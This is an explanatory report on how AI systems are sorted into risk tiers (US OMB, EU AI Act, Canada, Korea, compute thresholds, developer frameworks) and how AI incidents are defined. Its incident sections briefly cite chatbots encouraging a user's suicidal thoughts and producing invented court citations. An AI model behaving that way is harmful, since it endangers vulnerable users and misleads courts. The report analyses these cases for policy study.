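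Agencies must apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describe the main ones:

- testing before deployment and a documented impact assessment
- continuous monitoring of performance
- staff training and meaningful opportunities for people to intervene
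- remedies or appeals for people affected by a decision

Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that they complied. They must stop or pause high-impact uses that fall short, unless they have a waiver. An agency can waive a practice for a particular use, but it must track the waiver, report it to OMB and publish it with a justification. Brookings points out that the earlier policy also allowed waivers but did not explicitly require agencies to disclose them. Publication lets outsiders object, but an agency can still grant itself a waiver for the use that most needs the safeguards.

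The phrase "principal basis" is hard to apply when a person signs the decision. Suppose two agencies buy the same benefits-scoring tool. In one, officials look at the score only after they have read the file and reached a view. In the other, officials have four minutes for each case and nearly always accept the score. Only the second agency clearly relies on the score as a principal basis for its decisions. If both agencies describe their process as "an official decides with the help of a score", a reviewer could not tell the difference from their paperwork.

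Records of how often officials overrule the system would help show how much the score influences decisions. If officials depart from the score in only 2 cases out of 100, the agency would struggle to argue that the score is a minor input, although the officials could also have good reasons to agree with an accurate tool. A better test would be to have officials judge a sample of cases without seeing the score and compare the results. But the agency has to decide whether the tool is high-impact before putting it into use, when none of these figures exist.

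Canada mostly avoids this problem. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. But this means departments have to assess many systems that play only a small part in a decision.

South Korea also uses the term high-impact AI, but in a law that applies to private companies, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under the Act, a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, lending and decisions about eligibility for public services. The welfare tool would very likely meet both conditions.

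A Korean company must determine whether its own system is high-impact, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. Companies with high-impact systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, be able to explain results and keep records. The Korean rule is more predictable than the US one because it lists the areas it covers, and a company outside those areas does not have to consider the effect test. However, a dangerous use in an unlisted area stays outside the tier until the government adds it.

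Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower bar for the effect test. Under that law, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. A factor is substantial if it helps to make the decision and could alter the outcome. A score that officials treat as one consideration among ten could meet this test without being a principal basis for the decision. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over changes, so the 2024 text is a useful example of legal design but not a reliable guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

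### Training compute

All of these tests examine a particular use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to check one by one. The EU AI Act therefore has a separate class for the most capable models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). California and New York set the threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

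A developer can estimate the figure with a simple formula. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

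Regulators use compute thresholds because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, as long as the methods stay similar. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Training runs above the threshold cost so much that universities and small companies fall below it without a special exemption.

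The link between compute and capability weakens as developers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If the trend has continued, three years of progress would have halved the compute needed four and a half times, and a model trained with about 4 × 10²³ operations could now match one trained at the threshold then. This estimate is rough, since the study's range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a reduction of anywhere from 6 to about 150 times.

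Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of its training operations doesn't capture. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model use more computation on each answer. A specialised model for designing proteins may need little training compute and still be dangerous if misused.

As computing power gets cheaper, more companies cross any fixed compute threshold. Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They have to keep lowering it to cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage, but raise it to cover only the few most advanced developers, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

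In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model trained with less compute in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. Compute works better as a first filter for deciding which models to examine than as a measure of danger.

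### What developers think their models can do

Large AI developers have written safety frameworks that set tiers by capability. These frameworks describe dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two tiers. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

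Classifying models by their abilities comes closest to measuring what regulators worry about. A more efficient training method does not change the tier if the finished model has the same abilities. But the tier is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and developers often have to act while the results are still uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

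Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

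The example shows that a capability tier can be based on a forecast instead of a single model's test result. Anthropic's forecast was about its own research, so the tier described the developer's situation as much as any model. Acting on a forecast is reasonable here, because a company that waits until its research has clearly sped up may have little time left to prepare. But outsiders find it hard to check a forecast that depends on confidential data about unreleased models.

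The main weakness of these frameworks is that the developer writes the levels, runs the tests and interprets the results, while competing with other developers and often profiting from a quick release. It can also rewrite the framework. California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own commitments. The law still lets each company choose its thresholds, so two companies could put equally dangerous models in different tiers and both comply.

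### Who classifies what

| Method | What it classifies | Who does the classifying | When they revisit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's points system | A federal department's use of a system in decisions about people | The department, with outside experts checking from level II upwards | Before launch, then on a schedule and when functions or scope change |
| US federal "principal basis" test | An agency's use of AI in a decision or action | The agency | The agency updates its public list of AI uses at least once a year |
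| Training compute | A model and, in US state laws, also the company that trains it | The developer counts; in the EU, the Commission can also designate a model | When a model crosses the line, or when the Commission or state legislators move it |
| Developers' capability levels | A model, or the developer's overall rate of progress | The developer | When the developer assesses a new model or rewrites its framework |

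## Whether systems can be sorted reliably

The case for risk tiers rests on four premises:

1. Some AI systems are much more likely than others to cause serious harm.
2. Regulators or providers can tell which ones before the harm happens.
3. Riskier systems should carry heavier duties.
4. Tiers achieve this at a lower cost than examining every system in detail.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. Critics of the third object to treating rights as one more kind of risk. The fourth depends on the second, because tiers save money only if most systems are easy to place. If a provider needs a lawyer and an engineer to find the right tier for each product, it is still paying for a case-by-case review.

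Sorting systems into risk tiers can fail in two ways. Competent people may put the same system in different tiers, or they may agree on a tier that has little to do with the harm the system causes. The available studies mostly test whether people agree. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can compare the EU's tiers with a record of later harm.

### How many systems are high-risk

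The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The share mattered because of the cost of compliance, which a study for the Commission put at €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product at a company with 50 employees. Ben Mueller, an analyst whose own cost estimate Commission staff disputed, argued that the whole debate depended on the fraction of systems in the high-risk tier, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

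While the EU was still negotiating the Act, a German study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems used in businesses. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but the other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because most of the systems were industrial and the analysis did not include the Article 6(3) exemptions.

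A larger 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final text of the Act. It covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products, and places each startup in the tier of its riskiest use.

| Tier | Startups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
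| Could not be classified | 69 | – |

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups. Its numbers don't establish this, because it counted companies and the Commission counted applications. The average startup had about four uses. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about a quarter of startups would still have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). The true share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, since a company that sells one hiring tool may well sell another, but it could easily lie within the Commission's range. The reviewers also left out the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would move some startups out of the high-risk tier.

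The 69 unclassified startups are better evidence on the second premise. One sells software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will perform, which could be high-risk if it has a safety function. Another tracks people's movements on video for sports clubs and medical clinics, and its website does not make clear whether the system can also identify them. The companies presumably know these details, so these cases are harder for an outsider to classify than for the provider. Other cases are hard because the tier depends on a design detail. A tool that plans staff shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but can become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

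### Whether people choose the same tier

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, to classify short descriptions of eight systems under the draft EU AI Act. Four were textbook cases, such as a spam filter, and four had been described as difficult by earlier researchers. Each person classified four of the systems using the text of the draft and the rest using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a risk tier.

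The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By the usual convention, values below 0.67 are too low to support even tentative conclusions.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, textbook cases | 21 of 32 (66%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
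| Agreement, textbook cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Agreement among legal respondents, textbook cases | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Agreement among legal respondents, difficult cases | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Every value is well below 0.67, even for people with legal training. The tree's apparent gain in accuracy is two extra correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

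Respondents disagreed on the tree's first question, which asked whether a system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. For a system that recognises patients' emotions, about half thought it could not and chose the limited-risk tier, while the rest chose high-risk. They also disagreed about a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some saw it as an attack on human dignity that the EU should ban, while others saw it as a benefit to drivers and employers. Several respondents with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

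Most questions under the final Act are narrower, such as whether a use is on a list, so people probably agree more often on the answers. But narrow questions can be difficult too. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems under the final Act with a web-based tool. Eleven worked through real products from their own jobs while researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Of the 67, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of these had trouble with whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Answering that question may require knowing the details of some 20 other laws.

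The observed sessions also revealed mistakes that employees might not have noticed. Some employees considered how a person could misuse their system when the question was about its intended purpose, and so wrongly concluded that it was prohibited. Employees who knew the term "safety component" from machinery law could apply the wrong definition, because the AI Act defines it differently. Employees were more confident about products with a clear purpose than about products with many functions or an unfinished design.

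Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission published its guidance on these questions, and they studied difficulty and confidence more than accuracy. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would have several lawyers classify a few hundred real products from their full technical files, without seeing one another's answers.

### Language models as classifiers

The startup study first assigned each startup a tier by majority vote among five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two human reviewers then checked every result. The majority vote matched the final label for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%.

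That figure overstates the models' reliability. The reviewers saw the machine's answer before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely, and the total excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify. Almost all the corrections were also downward. The models put 197 startups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers moved 55 of them out (49 to low-risk and six to transparency duties only) and none in. Either the models caught every high-risk startup or the reviewers too readily accepted some lower-risk classifications, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

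In another experiment, reported in *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a language model and human experts agreed on the risk tier for about 90% of 138 AI uses. In the other 14 cases, the model answered "low risk", while the experts thought they had too little information to decide. A provider who asked the model about one of those uses would have received a confident answer when they needed to find out more.

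*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports on a system that looks up relevant legal text before it answers. The system identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios in a generated dataset, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It had more trouble distinguishing limited from minimal risk. Generated scenarios tend to include the facts needed for classification, which product websites often leave out. Newer models will interpret the Act better than the ones in these studies, but they still can't determine whether a battery program has a safety function if that information is missing from its description.

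### How US agencies apply "high-impact"

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and marked 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, under the Biden administration's broader test, agencies marked 351 uses (16.5%) as affecting rights or safety.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained one. This looks far more consistent than the answers of Hanif's respondents, but the same agencies did the labelling both times and could carry over their earlier decisions. The 32 downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32,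 the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which is the test in memorandum M-25-21.

Agencies differ widely in how many of their AI uses they label high-impact. NASA listed 425 uses and now has one high-impact use, while the Department of Veterans Affairs has most of the government's high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's explanation, that most of its systems are still in research, is plausible. The Department of Health and Human Services' count is harder to explain, since the department reported more uses than any other agency but very few high-impact ones. Officials from one department could label another's uses without seeing the original labels, to find out whether such gaps come from differences in the agencies' work or in how they interpret the test.

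Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision process at all. Officials would probably agree more often on that question, but like Canada's directive, it would cover many systems that play only a trivial role in decisions.

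### Why consistent ratings can still be wrong

Even if people agreed perfectly on how to sort systems, the tiers might not match the risks. Risk matrices illustrate this problem. They are tables that turn ratings for probability and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high, and organisations use them for problems as different as terrorism and highway construction. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) pointed out that little research had tested whether they improve decisions, and showed that their mathematics can mislead people.

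Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard is low risk if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above, and high if both are.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Severity | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Rating | Low | Medium |
| Expected loss (probability × severity) | 0.2025 | 0.09 |

Everyone who follows the rules will give these hazards the same ratings and deal with B first, although B's expected loss is less than half of A's.

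The errors get worse if severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild, as often happens. For example, suppose each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Hazards rated low have values between 0.25 and 0.5 on both scales, so their expected loss is above 0.125. Those rated medium have one value of at least 0.5 and another of at most 0.25, so their expected loss is never above 0.125. The matrix ranks every medium hazard above every low one even though the low ones have higher expected losses, so it orders these pairs less accurately than a coin toss would.

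Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges Cox's criticisms but still values matrices for starting useful discussions and making priorities more consistent. The matrix above also ranks the extremes correctly, because a hazard rated high always has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and one rated low never exceeds that. Dividing each scale into quarters would separate A from B more sensibly, but users would have to make finer estimates. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with numerical estimates and probability distributions. That is good advice where failure rates are available, but for a new AI product the numbers might be little more than guesses.

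The EU AI Act classifies systems by lists and legal tests instead of multiplying two ratings, so Cox's proof does not apply to it directly. But its tiers still group very different risks together. A tool that scores 200 housing applicants a year and one that scores two million are both high-risk, although an error in the second could harm ten thousand times as many people.

### Rights and acceptable risk

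Some critics reject the third premise when the harm is a violation of rights. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the tiers as the result of an abstract assessment by lawmakers, who leave the assessment of actual systems largely to providers and deployers. For example, a hiring tool that rejects one applicant in a thousand because of a disability violates that applicant's right not to suffer discrimination, even though the other 999 decisions are correct and an engineer might call the error rate low.

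Defenders of tiers can reply that a system's tier does not decide whether a violation is lawful. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to a low-risk system, and the Act bans some practices. Many rights also allow proportionate limits, so courts already weigh them against other interests. Since no authority can inspect every product, choosing which ones to inspect by their likely harm to rights seems better than choosing at random.

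This reply works as long as tiers only set priorities. It is weaker for people who never learn that software rejected them, because they can't use the other laws and so depend on the checks a higher tier would have required. The objection also applies to the second premise, since Hanif's respondents often disagreed because they had different ideas of what harms a right.

### Systems without a single use

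Another objection is that a general-purpose assistant has no one purpose to classify. An office worker might use it both to plan a trip and to compare job applicants. Yet *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU Act classifies AI agents by use too. The appliedAI Institute doubts that every product has one intended purpose, because many startups sell the same system to several industries.

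The usual approach, which the EU Act follows, is to classify each use separately and regulate the underlying model under its own rules. This works well when a company builds a recruitment product and has lawyers review it before launch, but badly when a manager pastes CVs into a chatbot, because nobody classifies that use.

The US inventories have the same problem. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that in April 2026 the Department of Energy relabelled Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. Copilot is a general office assistant. If most staff use it to summarise meetings and one uses it to decide who gets access to a dangerous site, neither label is right for the whole entry. The laboratory could list the second use separately only if it knew about it.

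### Providers who classify themselves

The timing of that change suggests a further problem, because agencies had until April 3 to apply safeguards to high-impact uses. In that month's update, the Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which freed those uses from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept the high-impact label on 90 deployed uses and filled in the compliance information, but moved four others out of deployment.

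Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding work. Copilot may never have belonged in the high-impact tier, and a deadline is a natural time to correct mistakes, but an agency that wanted to avoid the work would have made the same change. Even among the deployed uses that agencies labeled high-impact in their 2025 inventories, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

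Private companies have a stronger financial motive to choose the lower tier. The EU Act's maximum fine for misclassification by a small company is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A startup with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000, less than a third of the lowest estimate for a year's compliance. The fine alone gives such a company little reason to choose the higher tier. It has more to fear from an order to withdraw its product, or from customers who ask for proof of compliance.

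Having an authority classify every system would remove the conflict of interest, but also much of the savings that justify tiers. Random checks would cost less. If an authority re-examined 200 randomly chosen self-classified systems a year and found 30 in too low a tier, it could estimate that 15% of such systems are classified too low, give or take about five percentage points. It could then check whether the mistakes came mostly from confusing rules, which better guidance might fix, or from companies' incentive to choose a lower tier.

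## What counts as an AI incident

Incident records can test risk tiers only if the people who keep them agree on what to record, and so far they do not. The three most common general definitions are those of the OECD, the AI Incident Database and the public AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. The definitions sort events by whether harm has happened and how severe it is.

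| OECD term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly |
| Serious AI incident | The harm is a death, or serious harm of one of the kinds listed below |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society, perhaps beyond its own capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of AI could plausibly lead to an incident |
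| Serious AI hazard | It could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

Harm here means (a) injury or damage to health, (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident more briefly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated". AI lacks the clear definitions that aviation has, so the database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), published in October, sets out the current rules.

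In the version Sidhu and colleagues quote, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event, known or unknown, that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. An older version in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) has no clause about harm.

| | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Event, circumstance or series of events | Specific event or traceable episode | Sudden event |
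| Must harm have happened? | Yes | No, near harm also counts | No, potential harm also counts |
| Which harms? | Four listed kinds | Harm to people, property or the environment | Any, if the event is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| AI's part | Leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | "Implicated" | Not specified |
| Evidence | Not specified | An allegation is enough | The event must be public |

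### Whether harm has to happen

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has done harm. It classes near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident but did not, as hazards, along with many conditions in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, releasing a chatbot without checking how it answers suicidal users could already be a hazard. If the chatbot then gives a user dangerous advice but a friend steps in before any harm is done, that is a near miss. Other writers keep the OECD's list of harms but separate incidents from hazards differently. Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting, as described by Sidhu and colleagues, builds on the OECD's definition but counts near misses as incidents.

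The AI Incident Database also counts some near misses, which it calls near harm. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something outside the system that prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem.

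The OECD would probably still classify the robot that stops itself as a hazard. It would also be a near miss under Wei and Heim's working definition, which includes any event that could have caused harm but did not. The database's rule is practical, since safeguards block errors all the time and editors could never record them all. But it also excludes useful warnings, because a robot that has to shut itself down forty times a week has a fault, and its safeguard may eventually fail too.

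The AI Incident Database has a separate category, the AI issue, for dangers that have not yet produced an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that a backlog of such submissions had built up in the review queue because the definition of an incident was too "eventy" to admit them. A research paper that shows how to attack a type of model is an issue. It becomes part of an incident record only if an attacker uses the method on a real target.

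Editors often cannot tell whether harm happened. An early set of AI Incident Database labels for 100 incidents listed harm in 41 cases, a near miss in 15 and "unclear" in 44. Anyone applying the OECD's definition strictly to those records would have had to guess about almost half of them or set them aside.

### Which harms count

The OECD's four kinds of harm cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, and hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property. An attack on an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as such, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Harm can also occur before a product's release, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected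 works.

The AI Incident Database covers a similar range of harms, since its editors read "people, property, or the environment" to include civil liberties, reputations and political institutions. The definitions differ more in how small a harm can be. The OECD sets no minimum for an ordinary incident. Atherton and McGregor exclude "ordinary friction", such as a chatbot that fails to answer or a service that goes offline, even if thousands of users complain. But an unjustified account suspension can qualify, as can an error that a law firm has to correct in a court filing.

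Seriousness is also a matter of judgment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident serious, so two governments could adopt the OECD's wording and still record different events as serious. The EU AI Act requires reporting of any "serious incident", which it defines using its own list of harms.

### How closely the AI must be involved

An AI system is rarely the only cause of a harm, because people often contribute to it, as when a fraudster chooses a victim, a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, or a driver looks away from the road. An earlier OECD definition, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* quotes, covered events in which the development or use of AI "caused" harm. The 2024 definition also covers indirect effects but does not specify how indirect they can be.

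Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, which asks whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If so, the system is not implicated. Otherwise, it can be implicated even if it was not the main cause and nobody built or used it unlawfully.

Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on how precisely an editor describes the harm. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists a 2024 knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT in his planning. If the harm is "a man stabbed three children", it might well have happened without ChatGPT, but the chatbot may have made a difference if the harm is "a man carried out this particular plan". Describing harm this precisely makes it easy to implicate any tool that a criminal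 consults.

The but-for test can also leave out real failures. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly reject an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. The tool didn't change the outcome, so the test excludes the error, even though an employer would want to know about it.

A stricter test would admit fewer doubtful cases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a set of labels for the database. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, a harm counts as an AI harm under these labels only if it "can be directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour. This test would probably exclude the Zürich attack, but it could also exclude a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, where the link may be real but is hard to prove.

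A better solution is to include incidents with either strong or weak links to AI and record which kind of link each has. The OECD reporting framework described in *From deepfake scams to biased AI* moves in this direction. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, including the connection between the AI system and the incident. Researchers who only want cases in which the AI itself failed could then exclude those in which a criminal used it.

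### Whether an allegation is enough

The word "alleged" lets the AI Incident Database publish a record before a court or regulator has established the facts. Its editors do not judge whether a claim is true. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" until someone admits that the event happened or an authority makes a finding, and they keep that wording if a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record.

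If incident databases waited for proof, they would have large gaps, because court cases take years and many are settled without establishing what happened. But accepting allegations means that some records will be wrong and may name a company for a harm it did not cause, so totals from these databases count claims rather than confirmed incidents.

The OECD's definition has no rule about evidence, and the news reports in the OECD's monitor can describe an incident, a hazard or neither. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined records from the OECD, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in *Whose Risks Count?*, but first had to screen every OECD report for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it.

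AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to be publicly known. A hospital's confidential report to a regulator about an injured patient therefore does not describe an incident until the case becomes public. This definition suits a public database, which depends on public information anyway, but it would be useless in a law on confidential reporting.

### Six cases

The table below applies the three definitions to six cases. Atherton and McGregor give rules for five, and the sixth, the police officer, is already in the database. The OECD uses a deepfake scam and a biased hiring tool as examples of AI's harms. The remaining results follow from the wording of the definitions, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

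| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam using deepfakes | Incident | Incident | Incident if public, though a long scam is hardly "sudden" |
| Hiring tool whose bias shows only in statistics | Incident if the bias violates applicants' rights | Issue, unless a source identifies the decisions or the group affected | Doubtful, because nothing sudden happens |
| Driverless car that brakes late and hurts no one | Hazard | Usually an incident | Incident if public and serious enough to be an emergency |
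| Chatbot used by someone who later harms themselves | Incident if the chatbot contributed | Incident if a source credibly alleges that it contributed | Probably an incident if public |
| Police officer who misuses a licence-plate reader | Incident | Incident 1697 | Public, but perhaps not a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" |
| Invented citations in a court filing | Incident if they cause a loss or violate rights, otherwise at most a hazard | Incident | Incident if public and disruptive |

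The scam is the easiest case to classify. The OECD describes a woman who gave €830,000 to fraudsters after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her that she was talking to Brad Pitt. This is an incident for both the OECD and the AI Incident Database because both include deliberate misuse, even if the technology worked as its developers intended. If a bank employee had stopped the first transfer, the database would still have counted the scam as an incident because its definition includes near harm. The OECD would have counted it only as a hazard, unless the deception had already harmed the woman's mental health.

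With the car, it matters why nobody was hurt. If a pedestrian jumped out of the way, something outside the system prevented the injury, and the event is clearly near harm. If the car stopped itself a few centimetres short, the rule about built-in safeguards could exclude it. An editor would probably still include it, because Atherton and McGregor ordinarily treat an unsafe manoeuvre by a driverless car as an incident, and braking too late is hardly a safeguard working as designed.

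Chatbot use before self-harm is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because many people use chatbots and some of them will harm themselves for unrelated reasons. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for signs such as reliance on the chatbot or repeated harmful exchanges. A lawsuit that quotes months of messages in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts would meet their standard, but a news story that only mentions that the person had an account would not. Under the OECD's definition, the lawsuit alone would not settle whether the case is an incident, because someone would still have to establish that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

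Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. According to the district attorney's press release, he pleaded guilty to contacting his mistress thousands of times over nine months, and he used confidential police databases to track her, her partners and his own wife. The AI Incident Database's record adds that he reportedly used a licence-plate reader made by Flock Safety. He needed no AI to make the calls, but the tracking is different, because a network of plate readers can show where a car has been, while vehicle registration records normally give an owner's address. The but-for test therefore supports including the tracking but not the rest of his conduct. Someone studying police surveillance would want every such case, but the record would not help someone studying AI malfunctions, since the reader apparently worked.

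The court filing shows how the definitions differ on what counts as harm. Atherton and McGregor's test is consequential use, so invented citations are a product error while they stay in a private draft and become an incident once the motion is filed. One of their examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. Under the OECD's definition, someone has to identify a loss, such as the fees the other side paid its lawyers to look for cases that do not exist. If a clerk spots the problem within minutes and the firm corrects it at once, there may be no incident under the OECD's definition.

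### Harms that build up with no single event

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the same hiring tool, which shortlists 1,200 of the men (12%) and 1,000 of the women (10%). At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted another 200 women, but nobody can tell which ones. Each rejected woman sees only her own result, which looks like any other rejection, and a journalist has no identifiable victim to interview. Only someone with the figures for all applicants, such as the employer or an auditor, could discover the harm.

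The OECD's definition handles this better than the others because it includes a "circumstance" or a "series of events". Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A legal question remains, because a gap of two percentage points is not always unlawful discrimination. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which fits only if the event is the discovery rather than the harm.

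Atherton and McGregor accept a gradual harm as an incident if a source describes a bounded deployment and traceable decisions. In a hiring case, for example, an editor could record "women who applied to this employer" as the harmed group and date the incident to the first known biased decision. They classify a study that reports only a statistical disparity as an issue. This keeps the records specific, but the same harm can count as an incident or an issue depending on how much the employer discloses.

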